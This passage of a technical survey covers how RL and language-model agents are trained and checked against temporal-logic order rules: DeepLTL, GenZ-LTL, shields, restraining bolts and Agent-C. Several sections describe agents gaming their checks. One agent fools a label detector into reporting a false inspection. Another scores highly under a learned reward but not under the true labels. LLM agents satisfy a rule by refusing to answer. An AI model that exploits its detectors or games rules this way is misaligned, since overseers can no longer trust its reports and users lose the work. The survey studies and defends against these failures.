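Researchers have therefore tried to train a single policy that takes the task as an input and can satisfy formulas it never saw in training, an ability called zero-shot generalisation. How well this works depends heavily on how the task is represented in the input.

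### Rewriting the formula after every step

LTL2Action, which Vaezipoor and colleagues introduced in 2021, gives the policy the formula itself. After each step, a procedure called progression rewrites the formula into whatever the agent still has to do. For (¬b U a) ∧ F b, or "no shipping before the first inspection, and ship eventually", it needs two rules:

- ¬b U a becomes true if a happens and false if b happens without a. Otherwise it stays as it is.
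- F b becomes true if b happens. Otherwise it stays as it is.

| Formula before the step | Event | Formula after the step |
|---|---|---|
| (¬b U a) ∧ F b | nothing | (¬b U a) ∧ F b |
| (¬b U a) ∧ F b | a | F b |
| F b | b | true |
| (¬b U a) ∧ F b | b | false |

The four possible formulas correspond to the automaton's states "waiting", "inspected", "done" and "failed", so the current formula serves as the agent's memory. A neural network takes the formula's syntax tree as input, and the policy uses the network's output and the current observation to choose an action. The agent trains on randomly generated formulas.

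The network has to learn from experience what "until" means. Jackermeier and Abate (2024) point out in *DeepLTL* that the agent also can't learn endless tasks. Progression never turns "visit a again and again" into "true", so the agent would never earn a reward.

GCRL-LTL, a 2023 method by Qiu and colleagues, can handle endless tasks. It trains a policy to reach any single named region, then uses the task's automaton to plan a sequence of regions. The policy heads for each region without taking the next one into account, so it is short-sighted in the same way as HRM's sub-policies.

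### Sequences of things to reach and avoid

DeepLTL also starts from the automaton, but it gives the policy a whole path through it. For each move along the path, a program lists the labels that cause the move (the "reach" set) and the labels that would take the automaton to some other state (the "avoid" set). Labels that leave the state unchanged appear in neither. Since inspecting and shipping never happen at the same step, (¬b U a) ∧ F b has only one successful path:

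| Move | Reach | Avoid |
|---|---|---|
| waiting → inspected | a | b |
| inspected → done | b | – |
| done → done, forever | anything | – |

The looser formula F(a ∧ F b) gives the same table without the b in the "avoid" column. People often miss this difference when they read the two formulas, but it is explicit in the policy's input. Formulas that look different but have the same automaton also produce the same sequence, whereas LTL2Action would receive different syntax trees.

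One network turns each set into a list of numbers, and a second network reads these lists from the last step to the first, because the earliest steps matter most for the next action. If the path ends in a loop, the program cuts it off after a fixed number of rounds.

The agent trains on random reach-avoid sequences, one per attempt, rather than on formulas. It gets a reward of 1 for completing the sequence and −1 for triggering a label in the current "avoid" set, which also ends the attempt. Sequences start short and get longer as the agent improves. The agent also learns a value function, which estimates how well it will do on a given sequence from its current position.

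When somebody supplies a new formula, the method works as follows.

1. Build the automaton.
2. List the paths from its current state to a loop that contains an accepting state, and turn each into a reach-avoid sequence.
3. Follow the sequence with the highest estimated value.
4. When the automaton changes state, go back to step 2.

Jackermeier and Abate found that avoiding every other automaton state was too restrictive in practice, so their agent avoids only labels that would lower its estimated value by more than a set threshold.

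### How well DeepLTL does on new formulas

Jackermeier and Abate used three simulated worlds. LetterWorld is a seven-by-seven grid with twelve letters, each in two random places. In ZoneEnv, a robot with distance sensors drives among randomly placed coloured zones. FlatWorld has overlapping regions, so several labels can hold at once. They trained each method for 15 million steps per world, with five independent runs. The table gives the success rate and average number of steps to finish for some of the ordered tasks.

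| Task | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld: b avoiding a, then d avoiding c, then f avoiding e | 72%, 29 steps | 82%, 15 steps | 97%, 12 steps |
| ZoneEnv: blue and green, no blue before green, yellow after green | 14%, 417 steps | 85%, 451 steps | 91%, 300 steps |
| FlatWorld: orange, then magenta avoiding red | 63%, 94 steps | 0% | 100%, 53 steps |
| LetterWorld: twelve letters in order | 89%, 48 steps | 93%, 60 steps | 98%, 43 steps |
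| LetterWorld: six letters in order, avoiding another letter each time | 13%, 56 steps | 62%, 31 steps | 95%, 25 steps |

The sequences in the last two rows are longer than those DeepLTL trained on in LetterWorld, which had at most three steps. DeepLTL had the highest success rate, or tied for it, on all sixteen of the more complicated formulas in the main comparison, including those in the first three rows. It took the fewest steps on thirteen of the sixteen.

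A large automaton did not necessarily make a task hard. DeepLTL succeeded 98 per cent of the time on a LetterWorld formula whose automaton had 656 states. It succeeded only 82 per cent of the time on "reach f while avoiding a, b, c, d and e, then reach g", because the five forbidden letters occupy ten of the 49 squares.

Another test shows why it helps to consider the "avoid" sets when choosing a path. The agent had to reach a green or yellow zone before touching blue, and also visit magenta, in a layout where heading for green was dangerous. GCRL-LTL ignored the blue zone when it chose green and succeeded 9 per cent of the time. LTL2Action succeeded 50 per cent of the time and DeepLTL 80 per cent.

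### Trading certainty for speed

DeepLTL discounts every step because eventual discounting would not reward the policy for finishing quickly. Jackermeier and Abate accept that the resulting policy may satisfy the formula slightly less often.

The size of this trade-off depends on the discount factor, which was 0.998 in ZoneEnv. Suppose a safe route takes 100 steps longer than a risky one. The extra steps reduce the safe route's return by 18 per cent, since $0.998^{100}$ is about 0.82. If violations on the risky route happen at about the time the agent would have finished, a violation probability of $f$ multiplies that route's return by $1-2f$, because each violation replaces a reward of 1 with −1. The risky route then has the higher return whenever $f$ is below about 9 per cent. That risk may be acceptable for a robot that tidies a room, but not for a warehouse that must never ship an uninspected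 item.

DeepLTL could use eventual discounting instead, but it would then have to train on sequences drawn from a known distribution of formulas. Jackermeier and Abate did not test that version.

### One sub-goal at a time or the whole sequence

Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) argue in *One Subgoal at a Time* that the policy should take only the current reach-avoid pair as input. A policy trained on sequences of two or three steps may do badly on ten, but if the policy is given one pair at a time, its input is never longer than it was in training.

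GenZ-LTL also treats the "avoid" set as a constraint instead of a fixed penalty. It learns to predict the worst violation ahead and weights that prediction according to the situation, so the agent can't simply make up for a violation by saving time. Where the sensors allow, it also simplifies the policy's input. In ZoneEnv, it replaces the separate distance readings for each colour with two sets of readings, one for the zone to reach and one for the nearest zone to avoid. What the agent learns about reaching green zones therefore also applies to blue ones.

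On four long formulas in ZoneEnv, GenZ-LTL succeeded 98 per cent of the time on average, compared with 87 per cent for DeepLTL. On three endless tasks in the same environment, GenZ-LTL broke the "never enter" rule in 3 to 7 per cent of runs, and DeepLTL broke it in 13 to 39 per cent. On shorter formulas, GenZ-LTL was more reliable but slower, taking 255 steps compared with DeepLTL's 220.

In LetterWorld, the gap on long formulas was 95 per cent to 76, but some of it may come from how Guo and colleagues ran the test. They measured 81 per cent for DeepLTL on the first task in the table above, where Jackermeier and Abate had reported 97. Guo and colleagues made every policy deterministic, and on a small grid a deterministic agent can get stuck repeating the same moves.

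GenZ-LTL can also abandon a sub-goal after a time limit. If the formula allows "blue and green at once, or magenta" but the blue and green zones don't overlap, DeepLTL may keep trying to reach both at once, while GenZ-LTL switches to magenta when the time limit passes.

Planning only for the next sub-goal can fail when an early step spoils a later one. In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) changed ZoneEnv so that all green zones disappear once the agent enters a purple one. On the three tasks testing this, the success rate of GenZ-LTL, which plans one sub-goal at a time, fell to between 49 and 65 per cent. DeepLTL, which takes the whole sequence as input, scored between 78 and 89 per cent, and their own method, StructLTL, between 92 and 94. GenZ-LTL still finished faster on most tasks in this environment. The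 better choice therefore depends on whether the sub-goals interfere with each other, which can't be determined from the formula.

StructLTL keeps DeepLTL's sequences but replaces the sets of labels with short logical formulas. With four events a, b, c and d, the formula "a and not c" covers four possible labels: a alone, a with b, a with d, and a with both b and d. DeepLTL has to process all four, and this list grows quickly as more events can happen at once. A policy given "a and not c" can reuse what it has learned about a and c separately.

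The benefit was clearest in a simulated warehouse where an agent carries crates and vases between regions. One task was to pick up a crate and put it down in region B without dropping it on the way. StructLTL succeeded 95 per cent of the time and DeepLTL 67 per cent. A version of GenZ-LTL without the simplified sensor readings, which don't work in this world, succeeded 6 per cent of the time. Agents trained on combinations of at most two conditions were also tested on combinations of three. On six such tasks, StructLTL scored between 77 and 97 per cent, and DeepLTL between 4 and 78.

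### New symbols and new surroundings

All these policies can only handle a fixed set of events. An agent trained on "at the scanner" and "at the dock" has no input for "at position (3.2, 1.5)". A designer could divide the floor into numbered cells and treat each as a separate event, but the number of cells becomes very large in three dimensions, and the agent has to learn each cell from scratch.

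*PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) instead uses events with parameters, such as "gripper at (x, y, z)" or "holding cube n". For each kind of event, a small network turns the parameters into the numbers that StructLTL takes as input. This method gave success rates of 95 to almost 100 per cent with a walking robot that had to visit zones of any colour. Methods that divided the parameters into cells or added them to the observation generally did much worse.

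The new inputs were not enough for a robot arm that had to move cubes, because an arm moving at random almost never picks up the right cube and takes it to the right place. Cloete and colleagues added potential-based shaping that rewards getting closer to the current "reach" condition and further from the current "avoid" condition. Success rates rose from near zero to between 76 and 97 per cent. The measure of closeness can be rough because the shaping is potential-based.

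Another problem is that the formula leaves out an order the task requires. "Holding the cube and at the target" requires two conditions to be true at the same time, but the arm has to grasp the cube first. If the potential is based on whichever condition is further from being met, it guides the gripper to a point between the cube and the target. The designer therefore marks "holding" as a condition that stays true while the arm moves, and the potential then guides the gripper to the cube first.

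Training can vary the environment as well as the task. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) trained agents on random pairs of a reward machine and a floor plan. Most random pairs are impossible. For example, the task may be to open a red door when the floor plan has no doors. Their system, ATLAS, stores pairs on which the agent's current performance is well below the best return it has achieved. Impossible pairs never produce a high return, so they drop out. ATLAS can also create new pairs through small edits, such as adding a room to the floor plan or a step to the task.

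Agents trained on purely random pairs solved almost none of the test problems, while those trained with ATLAS did far better. One version of ATLAS started with only single-room floor plans, one object and one-step tasks, and made them harder only by editing them. It performed about as well as versions that started from varied random problems.

### Learning the labels from data

All the methods earlier in this section assume a correct labelling function. A designer can read labels directly from a simulator, but not from camera images. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) train a labelling function on a fixed set of recorded runs in which somebody has marked the events at each step. The agent can then take any reward machine that uses those events, run it on the predicted labels and compute its own rewards.

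This makes the reward reusable, but the agent still has to train a new policy for each new machine. It needs no new labels or reward function to do so. Li and colleagues report that the agent learned behaviours that never appeared in the recorded runs.

The agent also learns to satisfy the labels its classifier predicts, so the classifier's mistakes affect the agent's behaviour, as a hand-written detector's mistakes would.

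RM-VLM replaces most of the hand-marked data with a vision-language model that judges the images. Because this model makes mistakes, Parac, Ziakas and colleagues keep a probability for each machine state instead of a single current state. Suppose the warehouse agent is in "waiting", a real inspection happens on one step in ten, and the detector catches 90 per cent of inspections but gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of other steps. After one alarm, the probability of "inspected" is

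$$\frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.05}=\frac{2}{3}.$$

If the agent then ships, and a shipment is equally likely in either state, it receives two thirds of the usual reward of 10.

The machine can also rule out some false alarms. If it records that a drawer must be unlocked before it opens, a mistaken "drawer open" detection cannot complete the task while the drawer is locked. Parac, Ziakas and colleagues still need some correctly labelled runs to estimate the error rates. Those rates are averages over recorded behaviour, so they may be too low for a policy that has learned to exploit the detector's mistakes.

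### Compared with reward numbers and plain language

A designer could also train one policy for many tasks by giving it the reward settings as inputs, such as the inspection bonus and the shipping reward. This policy could learn any behaviour that is optimal under some setting. But on the open floor, no repeatable inspection bonus made "inspect once, then ship" the best behaviour, so the policy would have no setting for it. A reach-avoid sequence can specify the order directly, and the agent can reuse the skill "reach the scanner without shipping" in any task that contains it.

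Instructions in plain language can also state an order, and they can mention things that nobody has built a detector for. But the agent then has to learn from examples what "before" and "unless" require, as well as what a scanner looks like. In a formal language, the operators have fixed meanings, and only the events have to be learned. In Li and colleagues' experiments, their own method succeeded with limited data, while systems that learned to connect whole task descriptions with behaviour failed with the same data. That comparison is weaker evidence about models trained on very large collections of robot data, although Li and colleagues cite evidence that these also struggle with long or unfamiliar instructions. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues argue for formal instructions on similar grounds, but they don't test an agent that takes instructions in English. Translating English into a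 formula first would combine the two approaches, but it would introduce translation errors.

None of these agents can carry out a formula that uses a kind of event they have never trained on. PlatoLTL can handle a new position but not a new verb, such as "weigh", until somebody supplies a detector and the agent trains on the verb. A larger vocabulary also makes training harder. When Jackermeier and Abate increased the number of regions in FlatWorld from 8 to 20 without enlarging the network, success rates generally fell and varied more between training runs. They explain that if a training run leaves the agent unable to reach one region, it will fail every task that requires that region.

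## Checking and enforcing the order

Training on a specification makes compliance the agent's objective, but does not guarantee it. To know how often the trained agent follows the required order, a designer has to measure it. If even rare violations are unacceptable, something has to block them while the agent runs.

### Testing a finished policy

The automaton that generated the rewards can also act as a monitor. The designer freezes the policy, starts fresh runs, feeds their labels to the automaton and records the automaton's state at the end of each run. *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers* (De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues) uses four verdicts from research on run-time monitoring. A formula is permanently true or false if no continuation of the run can change its truth value, and temporarily true or false if some continuation can.

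| State at the end of the run | Full task, (¬b U a) ∧ F b | Ban on early shipping alone, ¬b W a |
|---|---|---|
| waiting | temporarily false | temporarily true |
| inspected | temporarily false | permanently true |
| done | permanently true | permanently true |
| failed | permanently false | permanently false |

For the full task, "permanently false" means that the agent shipped too early, and "temporarily false" means that it didn't finish. The designer should count these failures separately. If the tests check only the ban on shipping too early, an agent that never moves passes all of them.

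Suppose 300 independent runs contain no violations. If the true violation probability were 1 per cent, the probability of this result would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 0.049. This gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 1 per cent on the violation probability. In general, $n$ runs without a violation give a bound of about $3/n$, so a bound of 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000 such runs. A single violation in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

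A record with no violations is less informative when some runs don't finish. If only 100 of the 300 runs reach a shipment, the upper bound on the share of shipments made without an inspection is about 3 per cent.

The test runs must also be separate from those used to select the policy. Suppose a designer tests 20 policies that each violate the order in 1 per cent of runs, and keeps any that completes 300 runs without a violation. Each policy has about a 5 per cent chance of passing, so there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one does.

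The bound holds only for the policy, floor plan, starting positions and labelling function in the test. Compliance can change greatly under other conditions. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents customer-service rules, such as confirming a customer's identity before opening an order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed all the rules in 93 per cent of ordinary retail tasks, but in only 24 per cent of tasks where customers were trying to get something the rules forbade.

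### Specifications that pass the wrong runs

A run can satisfy a formula because the event that triggers its requirement never occurs. For example, G(a → F b), "every inspected item eventually ships", holds in any run without an inspection, so the monitor reports success. Counting inspections reveals this problem. If there are none in 300 runs, those runs haven't tested the formula.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) found that language-model agents answering questions about software could satisfy a rule by refusing to answer. The rule required every name, file path or number in an answer to appear in the output of a tool the agent had used, so a refusal that mentioned none of these satisfied it. When the prompt told the models to answer from evidence or refuse, the share of Gemma-4-31B's answers that satisfied the rule rose from 1.6 to 13.1 per cent, mostly because of refusals. Only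 3.4 per cent of its answers both satisfied the rule and were correct.

A missing requirement is harder to notice, because the monitor doesn't check for it. The rule "inspect, then ship" allows the agent to inspect one item and ship another. The monitor reports full compliance, so somebody has to review a sample of the successful runs and judge whether they are acceptable. A reported violation can also point to a mistake in the specification. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor for "skills", packages of tools and instructions for language-model agents. It found 34 confirmed violations, including a defect in one of NVIDIA's specifications that the maintainer acknowledged.

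An unreachable sub-goal is easier to spot, because run after run stops at the same stage. If the scanner is behind a locked door, every run that does not ship early ends in "waiting". An undertrained agent can produce the same pattern, so the designer has to test separately whether the sub-goal can be reached, for example by steering the agent to the scanner by hand.

### When the label is wrong

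A wrong label is the most serious of these failures because it can affect both the agent and the monitor. Suppose the detector falsely reports an inspection in 2 per cent of runs, before the agent has reached the scanner. In those runs, the automaton moves to "inspected" and the agent goes straight to the dock, so about six items in 300 runs leave the warehouse uninspected. The monitor uses the same labels, so it records an inspection before every shipment and gives an upper bound of 1 per cent on the violation rate, although the true rate is 2 per cent.

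More testing only adds false confidence. In 3,000 runs, about 60 items leave uninspected, while the bound falls to 0.1 per cent.

The monitor can still catch an agent that ships without any report of an inspection, or one that never ships. To find the false reports, the designer needs evidence that doesn't come from the detector. If inspectors open 150 shipped parcels chosen at random, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one uninspected item. A record of the agent's position would also help, because an inspection report made when the agent is four cells away must be false.

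Training can increase the error rate if the agent can influence the detector. Suppose sunlight falls on the cell halfway along the direct route to the dock on the open floor, and the detector may falsely report an inspection each time the agent enters that cell. A real inspection followed by shipping returns 4.305. If the chance of a false report is above about 27 per cent per entry, the agent gets a higher return by stepping in and out of the sunlight until the detector fires, and then shipping. At 50 per cent, this returns 5.51, and the trace still contains an inspection before the shipment.

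An agent's score under its own labels is weak evidence that it completed the task. In the *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* experiments, Li and colleagues trained a comparison agent on a reward model learned from data. In their robot-arm environment, this agent earned a high return according to that model but almost none according to the true labels.

### Experiments with noisy labels

An agent with uncertain labels also has to work out which state the reward machine is in. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of doing this. The agents received the true rewards during training, so the labels affected only how the agents tracked their progress.

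In one task, a robot had to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it couldn't reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. The simplest method treats the more likely label as certain. With this method, the robot often dug in a nearby pyrite cell that it rated 60 per cent likely to contain gold, then headed for the depot.

A second method keeps a probability for each machine state but treats every reading as independent. If the robot digs five times in a cell that it rates 30 per cent likely to contain gold, its estimated chance of having gold rises to $1-0.7^5$, or 83 per cent. The estimate should stay at 30 per cent, because either every dig in that cell yields gold or none does. With this method, the robot kept digging in the same cell.

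The most successful method trains a model to estimate the machine's state from the whole history, so the model can learn that repeated readings share the same error. The robot using this method dug in several different cells.

Similar errors appeared in the other tasks. A simulated car that treated likely labels as certain often reversed through red lights, because its only camera faced forwards. A cleaning robot that assumed its readings were independent often stayed in the hallway while its estimated probability that the kitchen was clean kept rising.

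In all four environments, estimating the state from the whole history worked nearly as well as having the true labels. But outside the gold-mining task, the model had to learn from 2,000 labelled runs in each environment. It also works for only one reward machine. Li, Chen and colleagues warn that the model could do badly if some transitions are too rare to appear in the training data.

The method in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* also has to learn the reward machine from traces, and it gives less weight to uncertain ones. Agents trained this way did about as well as agents with hand-written machines and better than agents that relied on a neural network's memory.

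### Blocking actions with a shield

A shield blocks actions that could lead to a violation. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, construct one before training starts:

1. Turn the safety part of the specification into an automaton.
2. Write a simplified model of the environment that lists everything that could happen after each action, without probabilities.
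3. Combine the two into a game in which the agent chooses actions and the environment chooses the worst possible outcome.
4. Find the states from which the agent can always avoid a violation.
5. During training and use, allow only actions that are certain to keep the game in those states.

One example of a shield controls a water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The tank is not yet overflowing at that level, but opening the valve could soon make an overflow impossible to prevent.

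The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. If it replaces actions, it has to stay in place after training, because the agent may never have learned to avoid the unsafe ones. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model.

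Enforcing safety can reduce performance. A shield would block the risky shortcut past the dock that discounting favoured, which would lower the agent's violation probability from 0.3 to 0 and its expected return by about 6 per cent. Because the shield's model contains no probabilities, it would block the shortcut even if the chance of a skid were one in a million. If every route to the scanner carried such a risk, the shield would block them all and the agent could never inspect anything.

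The model of the environment can be coarse, but it must include everything that could go wrong. If the wheels can slip and the model leaves this out, the guarantee no longer holds. The labels must also be right, because a label that wrongly marks the inspection as done unlocks the dock.

A shield can enforce "no shipping before inspection" by blocking actions, but it cannot make the agent ship. A program that steered the agent to the scanner and then to the dock would be doing the task itself, and it would need a model of the environment good enough for planning.

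### Adding rewards with a restraining bolt

A restraining bolt leaves every action available and tries to steer the agent by giving it extra reward for satisfying one or more LTLf formulas. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) takes the name from a *Star Wars* device that restricts a droid's actions. The bolt uses its own sensors to track the formulas and gives the agent the current state of each formula's automaton.

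The agent keeps its original reward and doesn't need access to the bolt's sensors. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues prove that the automaton states and the agent's own observations are enough to learn an optimal policy for the combined reward. Unlike a shield, the bolt needs no model of the environment.

One of their tests used the video game Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball to remove bricks. The agent's own reward was for hitting bricks, and the bolt required it to clear the columns from left to right. The same bolt worked for an agent that could only move its paddle and for one that could also shoot. Training for up to an hour produced a policy that followed the rule each time, though generally not the best one.

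These results don't guarantee compliance in other tasks. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues say the agent learns to conform "as much as possible". The designer also has to scale the bolt's reward to match the agent's original reward, and the researchers don't cover how to choose that scale in their paper.

### Combining the order with other rewards

The scale matters because the agent maximises the sum of the two rewards. Suppose the warehouse gives a reward of 10 for any shipment, and a bolt adds $y$ if the agent inspected the item first. On the open floor, shipping directly returns 6.561 and inspecting first returns $0.430(10+y)$, so the agent keeps the order only if $y$ is above 5.24. With the scanner further away, $y$ has to be above 13.23. A bolt reward of 10 is therefore large enough on the open floor but too small when the scanner is further away, much like the inspection bonus. The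 specification still defines the order correctly, but the agent can now break it to ship sooner.

When several specifications contribute to one reward, the total does not show which of them the agent satisfied. De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues merge several reward machines into one that outputs the sum of their rewards and can need far fewer states. Designers who do this should keep the separate automata for testing.

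Heavy penalties aren't a reliable solution either. *NormGym* (2026) tested agents that had to reach goals while obeying a norm they hadn't been told. Without penalties, one type of agent completed the task in every test on a familiar layout but obeyed the norm in only 6.7 per cent of them. With penalties of 20 for breaking the norm and 5 for collisions, the completion rate fell to 10.7 per cent, while the rate of completing the task within the norm rose only to 8 per cent. Completion may have fallen because the agents often waited. The test doesn't show what happens when the agent can observe its progress through a specification.

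Constrained optimisation lets the designer set an acceptable violation rate instead of a penalty. The algorithm looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi)\le d,$$

where $J$ is the expected return from the other rewards, $C$ is the violation probability and $d$ is the limit. A common method subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ for each violation and adjusts it during training:

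$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(C(\pi)-d)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The penalty rises while violations are too frequent and falls when they are below the limit. If every shipment pays 10 and there is no bolt, shipping directly returns 2.256 more than inspecting first with the nearby scanner, and 3.737 more with the distant one. The penalty settles near whichever figure applies, so nobody has to retune it when the scanner moves.

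The agent will use whatever violations the limit allows. With the distant scanner and a limit of 1 per cent, the best policy skips the inspection in one run in 100, because this raises its return from 2.824 to 2.861. The limit applies to the average over many runs, and the agent can exceed it while it is learning.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes another approach, by Neufeld, that puts the rules strictly before reward. The agent estimates violations and reward separately. It first selects the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one among them with the highest expected reward, so no reward can compensate for a violation. But if every route to the dock carries a tiny risk of shipping early, the agent will avoid the dock. A threshold on the violation estimates can allow small risks, but the designer has to choose it.

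### Order rules for language-model agents

Language-model agents act by calling tools, such as a function that opens a customer's order. Each call has a name and arguments, so a program can often label events directly from the record of calls. Many of the rules for these agents concern the sequence of events, for example "authenticate the customer before opening the order".

Kamath and colleagues enforce such rules with a system called Agent-C. Before each tool call, a logic solver checks whether the calls so far plus the proposed one could still be part of a run that follows the rules. If not, the language model has to generate a different call. After a set number of failed attempts, the system records an error without making the forbidden call.

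Agent-C was tested on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, with each test repeated three times. The table shows how often agents followed all the rules without Agent-C, and how often they completed the task within the rules with and without Agent-C.

| Model and tasks | Followed the rules without Agent-C | Completed within the rules without Agent-C | Completed within the rules with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
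| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

With Agent-C, every agent followed the rules 100 per cent of the time, including when customers tried to get round them. The design should produce this result, but it doesn't show that the formal rules capture everything the company wants. The agents also left between a fifth and two thirds of the tasks unfinished.

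Blocking a bad call helped agents complete more tasks in all six rows, perhaps because it gave them a chance to correct their mistakes. AgentSpec, an older system that checks calls against hand-written rules, completed 38.7 per cent of airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, slightly more than Agent-C, but allowed violations in about a fifth of them. Agent-C took 44 per cent longer than an unrestricted agent on ordinary tasks with the same model.

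Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on twelve kinds of task that required up to 50 tool calls, and found that order was the hardest part of a procedure for every model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct final answer 94 per cent of the time but passed only 15 per cent of the checks on the overall sequence of calls, so looking only at its answers would have missed nearly all of these errors.

They then tried two ways of intervening. In one, the system blocked a violating call and gave a warning, but allowed the call if the agent repeated it. This raised the compliance score, which runs from 0 to 1, for five of the seven models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 0.596 to 0.867, while the other two models, which had already scored well, got slightly worse. In the stricter version, the system ended the run after three violations of the same rule. Three models scored lower than they had with no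 enforcement, because they lost the chance to recover. Elkoussy and Perez also warn that stopping a real transaction halfway can cause harm.

The same rules can provide a training reward. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, basing half of its reward on compliance and the rest on the correct answer and similarity to a model solution. Its compliance score on the full set of tasks rose from 0.562 to 0.775, and its share of correct answers rose from 13 to 57 per cent. The trained model still broke many of the rules.

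*Soteria* (2026) verifies the agent's plan against the specifications before a run, then checks each tool call during the run because the language model may not follow the plan. VIGIL's monitor detected 95.8 per cent of violations, and 89.6 per cent of its alarms were correct, so blocking every flagged call would stop some legitimate ones.

These monitors also depend on complete records. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replayed recorded attacks from two security benchmarks and concluded that rules about an agent's history need reliable records of what happened and where the data came from. If the log omits a successful authentication, for example, the monitor will wrongly report a violation when the agent opens the order.
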